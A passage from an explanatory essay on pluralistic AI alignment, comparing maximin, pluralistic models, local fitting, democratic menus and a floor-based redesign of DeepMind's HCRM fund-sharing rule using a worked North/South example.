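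Maximin also depends on how the designer divides people into groups. Suppose North's cities and countryside have equal populations, and Z has 100% approval in the cities but only 10% in the countryside, while approval of X and Y is the same in both. If the designer treats the cities and countryside as separate groups, the least satisfied group under Z has 10% approval, and maximin selects X instead of Z.

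Small groups are hard to protect in practice. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF serves a minority worse as its share of the data shrinks, presumably because the minority's own reward model has less data to train on. The paper proposes using everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common.

Some data can't support egalitarian aims. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly into two camps with strong opposing preferences. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these populations apart, but HCRM's players each voted only once.

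### Several answers instead of one

A chatbot doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. Suppose someone asks how a town should divide a common fund. A model with Overton pluralism would present the range of reasonable answers. A steerable model would answer from a particular perspective when asked to. A distributional model, asked many times, would give each answer about as often as people in a chosen population do.

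- An Overton pluralistic model describes every reasonable option, here X, Y and Z. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a public considers acceptable.
- A steerable model recommends X when asked for North's perspective and Y when asked for South's.
- A distributionally pluralistic model recommends each option as often as people in a chosen population would.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in all three of their approaches to representing different values. If a model presents every reasonable view, somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and listing them side by side can create a false balance. Steering a model toward a group's values can reduce that group to a stereotype. A model that matches a population's answers will repeat harmful views as often as people hold them, and developers must first choose the population.

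*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering as a popular way to fit models to particular cultures. Overton pluralism, in which a system offers several perspectives, is also becoming easier to build. Earlier work combined the outputs of several models, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train one small model to offer several perspectives.

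Yet researchers have barely tested whether models capture disagreement within a country. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) classified 29 works by the kind of pluralism they sought and the people they used as a reference. Many of these works steered models towards countries or matched national distributions of answers, but none checked, country by country, whether a model covers the range of views that people there hold. A model for South would need to pass that test to show that it covers the views of the 35% who approve of X.

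These approaches suit advice better than decisions, because a chatbot can describe three ways to divide a fund, but only one can be used. For decisions, the closest equivalent of distributional pluralism is a lottery weighted by votes, like the one in the DeepMind experiment. Over many groups, such a lottery lets minorities win in proportion to their votes. But if a single town uses one rule for years, the lottery mostly leaves it to chance which residents will be unhappy with that rule.

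### Dropping the expectation of agreement

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) object to the search for one set of human values. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They argue that much thinking about AI alignment assumes that reasonable people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. In their view, deep disagreements often persist despite more education and discussion, and societies hold together through courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise.

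They therefore want AI systems to fit many local arrangements. Systems would have more information about their setting, communities would shape the norms of the systems they use, and those norms would keep changing in response to feedback. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would share authority. All of this would stay within basic safety guardrails maintained by the provider of the underlying model.

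Leibo and colleagues reject the charge of relativism, arguing that researchers can rigorously study which institutions keep conflict under control even if norms vary. But they make the case for a programme and report no experiment, so their paper can't show that locally fitted systems work better. The evidence on punishment also leaves open how much of the disagreement would last, since some of it may come from beliefs about strangers that experience could change. A designer doesn't have to settle this, because a rule meant to work next year must deal with the disagreements people have now.

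### The case against local fitting

A local rule can entrench a local majority. Under separate rules, the 35% of South who approve of X live under Y, and they lose the allies in North who would help them win a pooled vote. This matters most when the local majority is hostile to a minority, because the minority's supporters may live mainly abroad.

Training can make the imbalance worse. Suppose 60% of a society prefers answer A to answer B, and an untrained model gives each answer half the time. Halpern and colleagues give the standard formula for how training shifts these probabilities. One setting in the formula controls how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. At a setting of 1, the model gives answer A 60% of the time. At 10, it gives A 98% of the time and B, which 40% of the society prefers, only 2% of the time.

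Local fitting can also ignore differences within a country. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size prefer an option. A model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but gets the overall 50% exactly right. In the experiments on punishment and fairness, much of the variation was between people in the same country, so a model fitted to "Greek values" may suit many Greeks poorly.

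Someone also has to decide who speaks for a society. This means drawing its borders, choosing the respondents and approving the result, and a government is well placed to do all three. The proposed Emirati version of ChatGPT, for example, would follow national law. Leibo and colleagues would divide authority among several bodies, but that offers little protection where one government can give orders to all of them.

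Finally, separate rules fail when people from different societies share a fund. If two players from North and two from South form a group, the group can't use X for one pair and Y for the other. The 72.5% figure no longer applies, and the players must again choose among X at 57.5%, Z at 55% and Y at 42.5%. Conitzer and colleagues raise a related concern that if several AI systems are built, they may have to deal with one another and could conflict if their goals differ. They also warn that separating people into groups can create unnecessary divisions.

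Most of these objections also apply to a global rule. A global majority can mistreat a minority, a global average hides even more variation than a national one, and a company that sets one rule for everybody has more power than any single government. So although these objections are good reasons to limit local fitting, they give little reason to prefer pooling. The shared fund is the exception, because even careful local fitting cannot produce a rule that belongs to both societies.

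### Between one rule for everyone and one for each society

Several proposals combine a common set of minimum protections with local choice about everything else. Sorensen and colleagues want users to be able to customise models within guardrails, and Leibo and colleagues accept limits on what communities may choose. Minimum protections address the worst abuses by local majorities, but somebody has to write them, and Leibo and colleagues warn that supposedly neutral principles carry the moral assumptions of their designers. A short list is therefore easier to defend, since each added protection is another point on which societies may disagree.

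Designers could also offer a menu of rules and let each society vote. In the example this produces the same result as separate rules, with X in North and Y in South, except that residents make the choice. How much of a choice it is depends on who has the last word. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, set out levels of power that an authority can hand over to a democratic process:

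1. The process informs the authority, which interprets the results as it likes.
2. The process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
3. The decision is binding.
4. Binding votes start automatically when certain conditions arise.
5. The democratic system also decides when and how such votes happen.

A menu that residents can only comment on is at the first level. Residents need at least the fourth level, such as a new vote every two years, to remove a rule that disappoints them. Control over what goes on the menu belongs to the fifth level.

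If the options differ along a single scale, a society can vote on a setting. For example, residents could each name the cut-off below which HCRM should pay a contributor almost nothing. Averaging these cut-offs would reward exaggeration. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with three people whose honest ratings of an answer are 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The person who thinks it deserves a 3 can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6. Using the median cut-off would give people no reason to exaggerate, provided each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their own preference.

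### Redesigning HCRM

HCRM is a pooled design. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest giving minorities more protection through more sophisticated voting rules and better ways of selecting participants. The table shows what each approach would change.

| Approach | Change to HCRM | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled majority | Recruit players from each society in proportion to its population | Large societies outvote small ones |
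| Maximin | Train virtual players for each society and maximise the lowest society's share of the vote | Researchers must decide what counts as a group |
| Separate rules | Train one network for each society on local players | Mixed groups have no rule |
| Shared floor | Guarantee every player a minimum and let local votes shape the rest | Somebody has to set the minimum |
| Menu | Train several rules, explain them and hold binding local votes | Whoever writes the menu has power over the result |

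Maximin would need data that researchers often lack. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that even maximising average benefit across types of people may require knowing who gave which answer. The DeepMind team knew who was a head player and who was a tail player, so it could have protected those two groups. In the contest between HCRM and the libertarian rule, only 22% of head players in unequal groups chose HCRM, and only 23% of tail players chose the libertarian rule. The two rules are almost tied by the maximin standard, even though HCRM won the overall vote comfortably. A designer applying that standard would have to look for a third rule that neither group disliked so much.

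Separate rules would cost more, but the cost would not be prohibitive. Training a network for each of the 15 countries in the 16-city experiment would cost about $600,000, assuming each cost about $40,000, as HCMD-zero did. It would be cheaper to train one network on everyone's games, with the society as an extra input, so that small societies could benefit from what players everywhere have in common.

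A floor could take the form of a guarantee that nobody gets back less than they put in. The fund always grows by 60%, so there is enough money. If $C$ is the total contribution and $s_i$ is the share that the network gives player $i$, the payout becomes

$$y_i = c_i + 0.6\,C \times s_i.$$

The network then divides only the growth, and local votes determine how.

This floor is not neutral, because it limits how much a society can redistribute. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, full contributions grow by 9.6 coins. Even if the tail players received all of that growth, each would get only 5.2 coins, compared with 6.4 under the liberal egalitarian rule. But real head players contributed little under that rule when the others were poor, and each tail player gets only 3.2 coins if the head player keeps all 10 of theirs. Dividing the growth equally would give the head player 12.4 coins and each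 tail player 4.4, so all four could end up better off than if the head player stopped contributing.

Groups with players from both North and South would still need a common rule. They could start with one trained by maximin on both societies, play ten rounds under it, and then vote on whether to replace it. Any change would need a majority, so if the two players from North wanted X and the two from South wanted Y, the vote would tie and the compromise would stay in place.
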